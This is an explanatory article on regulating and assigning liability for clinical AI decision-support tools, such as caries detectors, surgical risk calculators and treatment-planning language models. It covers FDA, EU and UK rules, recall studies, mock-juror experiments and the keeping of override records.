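The criterion concerns what clinicians can review, which may differ from what they actually review. The dermatology physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues could see the software's sources but still gave up most of their correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong answer. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice properly. A useful test would include wrong advice and count how often clinicians noticed it.

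### The 2026 revision

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. In the law-firm commentary *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes this large.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
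|---|---|---|
| Risk score for a specific disease | A device | The FDA will not enforce the device rules in some cases |
| Single recommendation | A device | The FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| Explanation of the algorithm | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user, with the most important information first |
| Urgent decisions | Weighed mainly under the recommendation criterion | Weighed under the independent-review criterion |

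The FDA has said it will exercise "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single recommendation, which means that the software is still legally a device but the agency doesn't intend to apply the rules to it. It has not decided that a single recommendation meets the criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger find it unclear why the agency didn't reinterpret the criterion instead, and note that this approach leaves it free to change its mind.

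Moving urgency from one criterion to another affects who can benefit from the new leniency, although they also think the move makes no practical difference, because urgent software was a device before and still is. The leniency is only for software that meets every other criterion. A program that gives a single recommendation in an emergency now clearly fails independent review as well, so it doesn't qualify. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA staff, classifies several urgent examples this way.

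### A caries detector, a risk calculator and a language model

A caries detector is a device because it analyses an X-ray, even though the dentist can look at the marked tooth and disagree. The FDA also treats software as a device if it builds three-dimensional models from scans to plan dental surgery.

A surgical risk calculator that relies on typed-in patient information has a good chance of avoiding FDA regulation. The closest example in the FDA's guidance is software that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning before the operation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules for this software, but it would if the software analysed scans, or used near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate action.

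The American College of Surgeons' calculator predicts outcomes over 30 days, and for planned surgery the team usually has weeks to consider them. That seems closer to the guidance's transplant example than to its example of predicting heart trouble within 24 hours, which the FDA would regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency gives no cut-off between the two. An emergency calculator such as POTTER is harder to classify. The same formula could be exempt from enforcement when used for a planned hernia repair but subject to it when used for a burst bowel, where the surgeon has to decide within the hour.

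These calculators are also hard to review independently, because a surgeon can't retrace how the college's model reached 12%. A summary of the method and the test results may be enough under the 2026 guidance. However, the calculator treats an unanswered question as "No", which fits poorly with the recommendation to tell clinicians what information is missing.

These results are a little perverse because the caries detector needs FDA clearance, while the agency may never examine the pneumonia risk model, whose output is much harder to check than a mark on a tooth. A hospital that buys an unregulated model therefore has particular reason to run a silent test first.

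The third product is a language model that drafts a dental treatment plan from the dentist's typed findings. It is a device if it also analyses the X-ray. If it works only from text, it resembles software in the guidance that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, which a clinician reviews, revises and finalises. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for that software if only one option is clinically appropriate. For early decay, where dentists may reasonably choose between monitoring and infiltration, software that drafts a single plan might not qualify, but software that gives a ranked list of options could.

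The model's sources are a bigger obstacle. According to Faruq and Deoras, a program fails the medical-information criterion if nobody can verify that its information comes from accepted sources. This is hard to verify for a model trained on a large part of the internet. A system that answers only from named guidelines and shows the dentist the relevant passages has a stronger case for meeting the criterion. A written explanation alone does little to support independent review, because it may not describe how the model arrived at its answer.

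Software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a dentist who pastes a case into a general chatbot may be using a product that no medical regulator has assessed.

The FDA has not settled how it will regulate generative AI-enabled medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, and the accompanying page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The agency proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs the user and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A law firm's summary, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the proposal doesn't explain which functions are devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require.

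The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. In dentistry, that monitoring would depend on someone noticing the errors, and a patient who gets an unnecessary filling has little reason to suspect a mistake. Comments are open until 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has already received more than 500.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

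American law sorts devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. The FDA moved software that detects decay on X-rays from class III to class II, along with software that finds breast lesions and lung nodules, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Most such software reaches the market through the 510(k) process, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A new type of device with no suitable predecessor can go through the De Novo process, where the company must demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

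If nobody tested whether the first caries detector led to better treatment, a second company can show that its product is equivalent without testing this either, and a third can do the same by comparing its product with the second. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in August 2026, criticizes the whole process for allowing this.

Companies claiming equivalence must still provide evidence of how their software performs. For detection software of this kind, FDA rules call for tests showing that it improves readers' accuracy. Companies usually run a reader study, in which clinicians interpret stored images with and without the software and researchers compare both sets of readings with a reference standard. The ADEPT study of AssistDent had roughly this form.

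A reader study can show that dentists find more decay, but normally ends before anyone chooses a treatment. If the researchers in the Berlin trial had stopped there, they would have missed the rise in invasive treatment.

The FDA examines these studies closely. In April 2026 it refused a request from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several types of image software from 510(k) review, including the category that covers caries detectors. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency had put on hold every submission made under one product code over several years. The reasons for each hold included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies had already brought a similar product to market.

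The petition had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. The FDA answered that radiologists often don't know a patient's true condition until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. The same reasoning is the best argument for regulating caries detectors strictly, even though dentists can look at the marked tooth themselves.

### Why companies seldom test patient outcomes

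*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports such tests for about one in 450 cleared devices. The main reason for the low number is that companies can usually get clearance without these tests.

Outcome trials are also large and slow. Suppose 5% of patients need a root canal within five years and software could reduce that to 4% (both figures are invented). A trial would need about 13,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the researchers would have to follow them for five years. A company can finish a reader study with a few dozen dentists in weeks. By the time an outcome trial ended, the company would probably have replaced the software several times.

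The comparison process further weakens the incentive to run outcome trials. A company must pay the full cost of its trial, while a competitor may be able to use the proven product as its point of comparison. Insurers or public funders are more natural sponsors because they would benefit from knowing the answer whichever product won.

### Recalls of AI devices

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA against the agency's recall database in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these, and delays or loss of function caused 44.

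Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) took place within a year of clearance. But the study estimates that 96.6% of AI devices went their first year without a recall, and 91.8% went five years.

Lee and colleagues describe the 43% as about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem because many AI devices were new when the study ended. A device cleared in 2023, for example, could not yet have been recalled in its fourth year. Early recalls would make up a large share of the total for any group of new products.

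The count also depends on how the researchers define a recall. They counted each pairing of a device with an FDA recall number, so one fault affecting several products could appear several times. Recalled devices had three recalls on average, but the number varied widely. A Department of Health and Human Services spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the figures. Another analysis, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found recalls for 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), at a median of 1.2 years after the FDA's decision. Both studies found that recalls were uncommon and tended to come early.

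Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the clearance period and the medical specialty. A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also linked missing information about clinical studies to a higher risk of recall. Neither result proves that more testing would have prevented the recalls, because careless companies may both test less and make more mistakes. A company may also have tested its device without the results appearing in the public summary.

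Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors may lead to hasty launches. Larger sales could also explain the difference, since more users will find more faults.

A recall doesn't establish that a patient was harmed, and it may require only an update, as with the TruDi curette. The absence of recalls is also poor evidence of safety, because the study left out faults that companies fixed through ordinary software updates. A caries detector that marks too many sound teeth might never be recalled, since each false mark looks like a normal error.

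### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no exemption like the American one for advice that clinicians can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. An outside body must assess software in all three classes before it can carry the CE mark.

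A caries detector is therefore at least class IIa. The irreversibility of drilling could justify a higher class, though the top class is meant for more serious harm than the loss of a little enamel. The difference from the United States is greater for surgical risk calculators. If the maker intends the estimate to guide an individual patient's treatment, the software is at least class IIa, and possibly higher if a wrong estimate could lead to a fatal decision. The same rule would apply to a language model sold for treatment planning.

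Such products also fall under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which classes AI as high-risk when it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. The manufacturer must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The hospital or practice must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

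These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments effective from 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety certification, such as medical devices.

The oversight duty's effect on decisions depends on how companies meet it. An inspector might accept a button for dismissing marks and a paragraph about automation bias. But the clinicians in the experiments on wrong advice were already free to disagree with it, so these measures may not be enough to improve decisions.

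Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations of 2002, which derive from older EU law. Under them, some software that would need outside assessment in the EU can stay in the lowest class, where the manufacturer declares its own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has said it intends to tighten this classification. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to monitor their devices in use more actively and report serious incidents sooner.

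### Who decides, and what to record

Professional bodies mostly agree that clinicians should make the decisions. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for this reason and, according to Healthcare Brew, holds that AI should not make decisions without oversight by a health professional. The American Dental Association used the same term in a 2022 white paper on AI in dentistry. The American College of Surgeons states in a disclaimer on its risk calculator that the estimates don't replace a clinician's advice and that the college isn't responsible for decisions based on them.

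The college's disclaimer reminds surgeons to use their own judgement, which is good advice, and protects the organisation that supplied the number. It does not help surgeons decide when to disbelieve the calculator.

British guidance is more specific about records, although it was not written with this kind of software in mind. The General Dental Council's *Standards for the Dental Team* (2013) requires dentists to keep complete and accurate records, made at the time of treatment. It also requires them to put patients' interests before those of any business, so a practice owner's wishes are little justification for drilling every lesion the software marks.

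In *Good Surgical Practice* (2014), the Royal College of Surgeons of England expects a surgeon's operation note to include the findings, any complications, and any extra procedure with the reason for it. The note should also identify implants by serial number so that someone can trace a faulty one. The same reasoning supports recording the product and version of any software the surgeon used.

A useful dental record would contain the dentist's own finding, the software's mark, the sensitivity setting and her decision. When she fills a lesion in the enamel, she should also record what she saw or felt in the mouth that justified drilling. Writing only "AI detected caries" is not enough, because it leaves out her reason for treating the tooth.

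## Who is liable when a recommendation is wrong

To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes this framework for both the United States and Germany. A dentist's note explaining why she drilled a tooth can become evidence in such a claim.

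Clinicians seldom dispute that they owe a duty of care once treatment has begun. They breach it by falling below the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonable clinician in the same field and circumstances. American courts traditionally looked to custom, what other clinicians normally do, though some states now use a broader test of what a reasonable physician would do. Where competent clinicians disagree, a clinician usually meets the standard by following a practice that a respectable minority accepts. In the United States, each side hires expert witnesses, and a jury usually chooses between them. German courts routinely appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

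A clinician who follows a wrong recommendation isn't necessarily negligent, because a reasonable clinician can sometimes follow bad advice. Courts have given little guidance on when following it is reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues studied an invented case partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI. Most malpractice claims settle privately, and the two Texas suits over the TruDi navigation system were ongoing in February 2026.

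Lawyers therefore reason from general principles. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen distinguished cases by whether the software's advice matched standard care and whether the physician followed it. They concluded that the safest course for physicians under existing law was to use AI to confirm their decisions and to stay within standard care when the AI's advice conflicted with it.

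### An unnecessary root canal

Suppose a dentist sees a dark area at the root tip of a lower premolar. It could be an infection or the normal opening in the jawbone that a nerve passes through. An ordinary check is to touch the tooth with something cold, since a tooth with a dead pulp usually doesn't respond. In every version below, the patient has a root canal and later learns she didn't need it.

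| Software's advice | Dentist's decision | What happened | Likely result under the traditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: do the cold test first | Follows it | The healthy tooth failed to respond, so she treated it | No breach |
| Standard: do the cold test first | Rejects it | She treated the tooth without testing it | Breach |
| Non-standard: treat because of the dark area alone | Follows it | She treated the tooth without testing it | Breach |
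| Non-standard: wait, despite test results that normally lead to a root canal | Rejects it | She treated the tooth as most dentists would, but the software was right | No breach |

Under this rule, a dentist's liability depends on whether she gave standard care. Following the software neither protects her nor counts against her. For example, she can cite the program's mark as her reason for suspecting an infection, but not as her reason for skipping the test.

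The patient should have little trouble proving causation, because the dentist removed a living pulp. The larger obstacle is the cost of suing. If the treatment and a crown cost a few thousand dollars, a lawsuit could easily cost more than the patient would recover, particularly if she has to pay an expert witness. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore probably a weak deterrent against unnecessary root canals, and weaker still against unnecessary fillings.

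### A high-risk score that the surgeon ignored

Suppose a man is due to have part of his bowel removed for cancer. The hospital's model rates his risk of a severe complication as high. The surgeon ignores the score and operates the following week, and the man has a heart attack.

A score is only an estimate, so the man's lawyer has to show what a reasonable surgeon would have done after seeing it. If the man had chest pain when climbing stairs, most surgeons would have sent him to a heart specialist anyway, so ignoring a recommendation to do so would probably be a breach. If he seemed fit and the software recommended four weeks of physical training that few hospitals offer, the surgeon could defend operating without it as normal practice. That defence would be weaker at a hospital that had adopted fixed care packages for high-risk patients, as in the Danish AID-SURG programme, because the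 lawyer could cite the hospital's own protocol.

The patient can also be harmed when the surgeon follows the advice. If the surgeon sends the man to the specialist, who finds nothing wrong, and the man then has a heart attack, the surgeon is probably not in breach of duty. If the surgeon postpones the operation for training and the tumour blocks the bowel in the meantime, he may have to show that a respectable body of surgeons would also have waited.

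Causation is much harder to prove here than in the dental case. In most American courts, the man must show that acting on the score would more likely than not have prevented his injury. Taken at face value, the AID-SURG results mean that preparation spared about 9 of every 28 patients who would otherwise have had a severe complication. That is a 32% chance for any one of them, and he needs more than 50%. Some American states let patients claim for the loss of a chance. Elsewhere, he would need evidence about his own case, such as a blocked heart artery that a test would have revealed.

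### How mock jurors judge the four combinations

The traditional rule is based on the assumption that jurors care about standard care and not about the software. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this assumption in March 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They sought a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults. After excluding about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks, they analysed answers from 1,356.

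Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard dose (4,500 mg). The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

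Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely on medical experts rather than jurors.

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
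| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

The paper prints the physicians' rating for accepting non-standard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale. Its other figures imply 6.07.

In 2020, jurors rated a physician who rejected non-standard advice from software more than a point lower than one who accepted standard advice, although both gave the usual dose. The physician who rejected the advice even scored slightly worse than one who followed the software's recommendation to give five times the usual dose. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people give credit both for standard care and for following the software, so rejecting unusual advice doesn't necessarily make a physician safer.

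The study's design makes rejecting advice look worse than it might in other cases. Every story ended in harm, so physicians who accepted the advice had followed a wrong recommendation, and physicians who rejected it had turned down a correct recommendation. Some participants may have blamed the physicians who rejected the advice for missing a chance to avoid the harm, rather than for disagreeing with a machine.

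Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The four ratings came in the same order, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes to AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023, and the question was worded slightly differently. Nearly half of the Americans in the second experiment dropped out or failed the checks. The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople and rated both kinds of acceptance about equally, which doesn't suggest that German experts would punish colleagues for following unusual advice.

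### When the software sees what the radiologist missed

In these experiments the physician chose a dose. A dentist more often has to choose between her own reading of an image and the software's, and the closest evidence on how jurors would judge her comes from radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. In the study, 652 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain, and another 682 read about one who missed lung cancer. They then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

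Within each group, the researchers randomly varied what they told participants about the software. They told some its false omission rate (the share of images it labels normal that are abnormal) or its false discovery rate (the share of its positive findings that are wrong). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of participants who sided with the patient.

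| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but it looked worse when the software had been right. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". Disclosing the software's false discovery rate seems to have removed the penalty for the brain bleed. For lung cancer, the penalty shrank by less than six points, and with about 136 people in each subgroup, that change could be due to chance.

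Disclosing the software's error rate can help defend a radiologist who is sued for missing an abnormality. High accuracy made the mistake look understandable when the software had missed the abnormality too, and low accuracy gave the radiologist a reason to doubt the software when it had marked the abnormality.

A dentist who dismissed a correct mark could defend that decision by citing the software's false discovery rate, the share of its marks that are wrong. That rate depends on how common decay is among the patients examined, so each side could choose a figure that suits it. A fair figure would come from the dentist's own practice or from patients like the one who is suing.

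### Reading the image twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, they presented 282 people with another case of a missed brain bleed. The software correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage.

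Half of the participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the software's result, and 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. The others read that he had interpreted it once without the software and again with it, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0002). The 52.9% is close to the share who sided with the patient when no AI was involved, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026).

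This gives dentists another reason to record a reading before they see the software's marks, although experiments have produced conflicting results on whether that order improves accuracy. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process and see a single reading as passive deference to the software. Deference seems an odd explanation, since the radiologist disagreed with the software in both versions. Perhaps jurors gave him credit for looking twice. The study can't show whether they did, because it didn't include a radiologist who looked twice with the software on. It also didn't test cases in which the software misses the abnormality.

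### Why many cases won't reach a jury

Price and colleagues object that jurors' opinions may matter less than these experiments suggest. If no one disputes that a physician gave standard care, a judge can rule in her favor before a jury hears the case. A physician who rejects non-standard advice and gives the usual dose would therefore probably win, even though mock jurors gave that combination the second-lowest rating. Real jurors also hear competing experts, receive instructions on the law and deliberate together, whereas the participants answered alone after reading a short text.

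The objection is strongest where a guideline gives a clear answer, as with the usual dose of a drug. It is weaker against the radiology experiments because no guideline settles whether a careful radiologist would have noticed a particular bleed. The patient can usually find an expert who says yes, and the case may then go to a jury. Many disputes over dental X-rays would be similar, because dentists disagree so much about what the images show.

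Settlements also depend partly on what a jury might do. If both sides expect jurors to give weight to the fact that the dentist ignored the software's mark, her insurer will probably offer more money.

None of the participants judged a dentist or a surgeon, so the results apply to those professions only indirectly. The radiology studies also cover only missed disease, not unnecessary treatment. If dentists conclude that they should treat every marked lesion, they may protect themselves against claims over missed disease by drilling and filling more healthy teeth. In radiology, Baird says, the same kind of caution leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

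### Hospitals and dental chains

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so a patient who can sue the surgeon can often sue the hospital as well. Suing the hospital is harder when the surgeon is an independent contractor, as many American surgeons are, but in many states the hospital is still liable if the patient reasonably believed the surgeon worked for it.

A hospital can also be negligent itself. It chooses the software, often sets the threshold, and can see results from hundreds of patients, while each surgeon sees only a few. Suppose its records show that about three times as many patients have complications as a model predicts, as happened in one test of the American College of Surgeons' calculator. If the hospital keeps using the model without correcting it or warning anyone, a patient who agreed to surgery because of the low figure has a stronger argument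 against the hospital than against the surgeon who quoted it. The patient would still have to prove that he would have refused the operation if he had known the true risk, and that refusing would have spared him the injury.

Many American states allow only dentists to own a dental practice, so a dental chain often acts as a management company that supplies staff, billing and software. If a patient sues over an unnecessary root canal, the company can say that the dentist alone made the decision. The patient's lawyer would look for signs that the company influenced it, such as bonuses tied to revenue or lists of teeth that the software had marked and dentists had left untreated. A message with the question that dental staff described to Joanna Stern, "Why didn't you drill it?", could damage the company's defense more than the software's mistake.

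### Suing the manufacturer in the United States

A patient can sue the software's maker for negligence or under product liability law, which lets her claim for a defective design or an inadequate warning. Some of these claims are strict, meaning she doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

Strict liability applies to products, and it is not always clear that software is one. American courts developed the doctrine for physical goods, and the law varies by state. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a risk score used in New Jersey bail decisions was not a product under that state's law. A surgical risk score is similar because it also turns facts about a person into an estimate that someone else uses to make a decision. Other courts have allowed product liability claims about software to proceed. Where strict liability is unavailable, the patient can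 still try to prove negligence.

Federal law also blocks some claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest form of review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) process, because that process tests equivalence to an older device more than safety. Most dental image software takes the 510(k) route, so its makers usually can't rely on *Riegel*. Makers of risk calculators that the FDA has never reviewed can't rely on it either.

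The maker's most promising defence is probably that the clinician is a learned intermediary. Under this rule, a company that sells drugs or devices for professional use meets its duty to warn by warning the clinician, who knows the patient and can decide what to tell them. The defence suits a caries detector well, because the dentist can examine the tooth and only she can combine the detector's mark with what she finds.

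But the rule concerns warnings, so it doesn't excuse a defective design, and it applies only if the company properly informed the clinician. A manual that gives an overall specificity of 94% doesn't do that if it omits an important error, such as the program often mistaking the nerve opening for an infection. The rule also depends on the company communicating with the patient through the clinician. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court refused to apply it to a contraceptive advertised directly to women. A lawyer might argue, by analogy, that a company that designs coloured overlays to persuade patients can't treat the dentist as its only audience. That would be a new argument, and a court could well reject it, since the dentist still controls what the patient sees.

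The contract between the software company and the hospital may matter as much as any of these rules. Companies can ask buyers to cover the cost of claims, and a hospital that agrees may end up paying for the software's faults.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes claims against software makers easier. It expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

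A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider how the company described the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and any recall. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to do so. This seems to apply well to a program that wrongly indicates that a surgeon has achieved the critical view of safety. It applies less clearly to a caries detector, since its purpose is to find disease. Official approval doesn't by itself rule out a defect, according to the law firm Matheson in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

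One wrong mark probably wouldn't make a caries detector defective, because all such programs sometimes mark sound teeth as decayed, and dentists know this. A patient would have a better case against the company if it advertised a specificity of 95% but tests in ordinary practices found 80%.

Patients can rarely inspect a model themselves, so the directive helps them with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, the court must also presume them once the patient shows they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

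Two provisions limit the defences that companies favour. A contract can't exclude liability to the injured person, so a disclaimer telling clinicians to rely on their own judgement doesn't protect a company whose product is defective. If both a defect and somebody else's act caused the damage, the company still owes the patient full compensation, even if the dentist should have noticed the wrong mark. The company can still argue that its software was safe when a dentist checked the marks as instructed, and so wasn't defective.

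Hospitals may count as manufacturers too. The directive covers anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service. A hospital that builds its own risk model, or retrains a purchased one on its own patients, could be liable even if it wasn't at fault. A public hospital might argue that it didn't put the model into service "in the course of a commercial activity", as the definition requires, and courts will have to decide what that phrase means.

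The directive originally applied to products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026". The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changes this to after 8 December, so a product first sold on 9 December is covered. Member states must also pass national laws by 9 December. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in *Same Rules; Different Routes* (3 November 2026) that only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress.

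Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive. A dental practice could therefore use two programs under different rules for years, depending on when each went on sale. A substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. This could matter a lot for software that companies retrain often.

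The directive doesn't change what a patient must prove in a negligence claim against a dentist. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault, including rules on disclosure and a presumption of causation in some cases. In February 2025 it announced that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). National tort law therefore still governs claims that a clinician or hospital was careless, as Baker McKenzie notes.

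The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on treating software and AI as products under Britain's strict liability rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and a final report should follow late that year.

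### Whether it is fair to blame the clinician

Some people think it unfair to blame a clinician for an error she could not have detected. Software companies reply that only the clinician can examine the patient, so she should make the final decision and be responsible for it.

The reply holds for the root canal because the dentist could have discovered the error with ordinary care, whatever was wrong with the program. A cold test takes about a minute, and an X-ray from a slightly different angle can show whether the dark area moves away from the root, as it should if it is the nerve opening.

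Holding the surgeon liable works badly when the surgeon relied on a falsely low risk estimate. An examination may show that the patient is frail, but not that the model underestimates complications threefold at that hospital. The hospital could discover this by comparing predictions with results, and the developer could discover it by testing the model elsewhere. If liability is meant to prevent future errors, it should fall on whoever could have discovered this one at reasonable cost.

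Many errors fall between these cases. In the Nottingham experiment, mammogram readers using a program overlooked many cancers that it had missed, but they found those cancers when working alone. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that his team had also seen incorrect software results lead radiologists into errors they hadn't made alone. A company that sells software knowing it has this effect can't fairly say the clinician was free to disagree.

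Malpractice law requires only that a clinician be reasonable, so a dentist who accepts the software's wrong mark may not be in breach if most careful dentists would have accepted it too. But if dentists in general stop checking the marks, courts could come to treat that habit as the custom by which they judge each dentist. A patient whose tooth was needlessly drilled would then have no claim against any dentist who followed it.

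If the clinician is excused, the injured patient bears the loss unless somebody else pays. In Europe, the manufacturer may now have to pay if the product was defective. Denmark also has a public scheme that compensates many injured patients without requiring them to prove that a particular clinician was careless. American patients usually have to find someone to sue, so protecting clinicians there while also limiting product claims would leave more patients without compensation.

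### Override records as evidence

Dental and hospital software can store what it showed, when, and what the clinician did next. In an American lawsuit, the patient's lawyer can usually demand those records. Baird describes the risk in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

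A record containing only "flag dismissed, 10:42" is probably the worst kind for the defence, because it proves that the clinician saw the warning but gives no sign that she thought about it. Adding a short reason, such as "Marked area moves on the angled X-ray; tooth responds normally to cold", shows that the dentist investigated, even if an infection appears a year later. The dentist has to record the reason when she makes the decision, because a jury will have less faith in an explanation written after the patient complained.

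A record of the marks a dentist accepted can also be evidence. If the log shows that she approved every mark within two seconds, a patient with an unnecessary root canal can argue that nobody really read the X-ray. A reading she saved before the marks appeared would help her if she had already suspected the same tooth, but it would hurt her if she had called the tooth healthy and then changed her mind without doing another test.

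A surgeon's decision to override a risk flag is easy to misjudge in hindsight. If 100 patients each have a 20% risk of a severe complication and the surgeon operates on all of them, about 20 will have one, even if every decision to operate was right. Only those 20 are likely to consult a lawyer, and the jury will see in each of their records a warning that the surgeon overrode and an injury that followed. The defence would need the other 80 records to show that most flagged patients had no severe complication, but those patients' privacy may make the records hard to produce.

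A hospital that keeps fewer records to limit its liability also loses the evidence that a careful clinician would need as a defense, and a court may hold missing records against whoever should have kept them. Regular audits can also create evidence against a hospital, because an audit that finds a fault proves that the hospital knew about it. Most American states protect some internal quality reviews from use in lawsuits, although the protection varies and generally doesn't extend to the patient's own chart. A hospital that wants honest audits should find out which of its records are protected before it starts.
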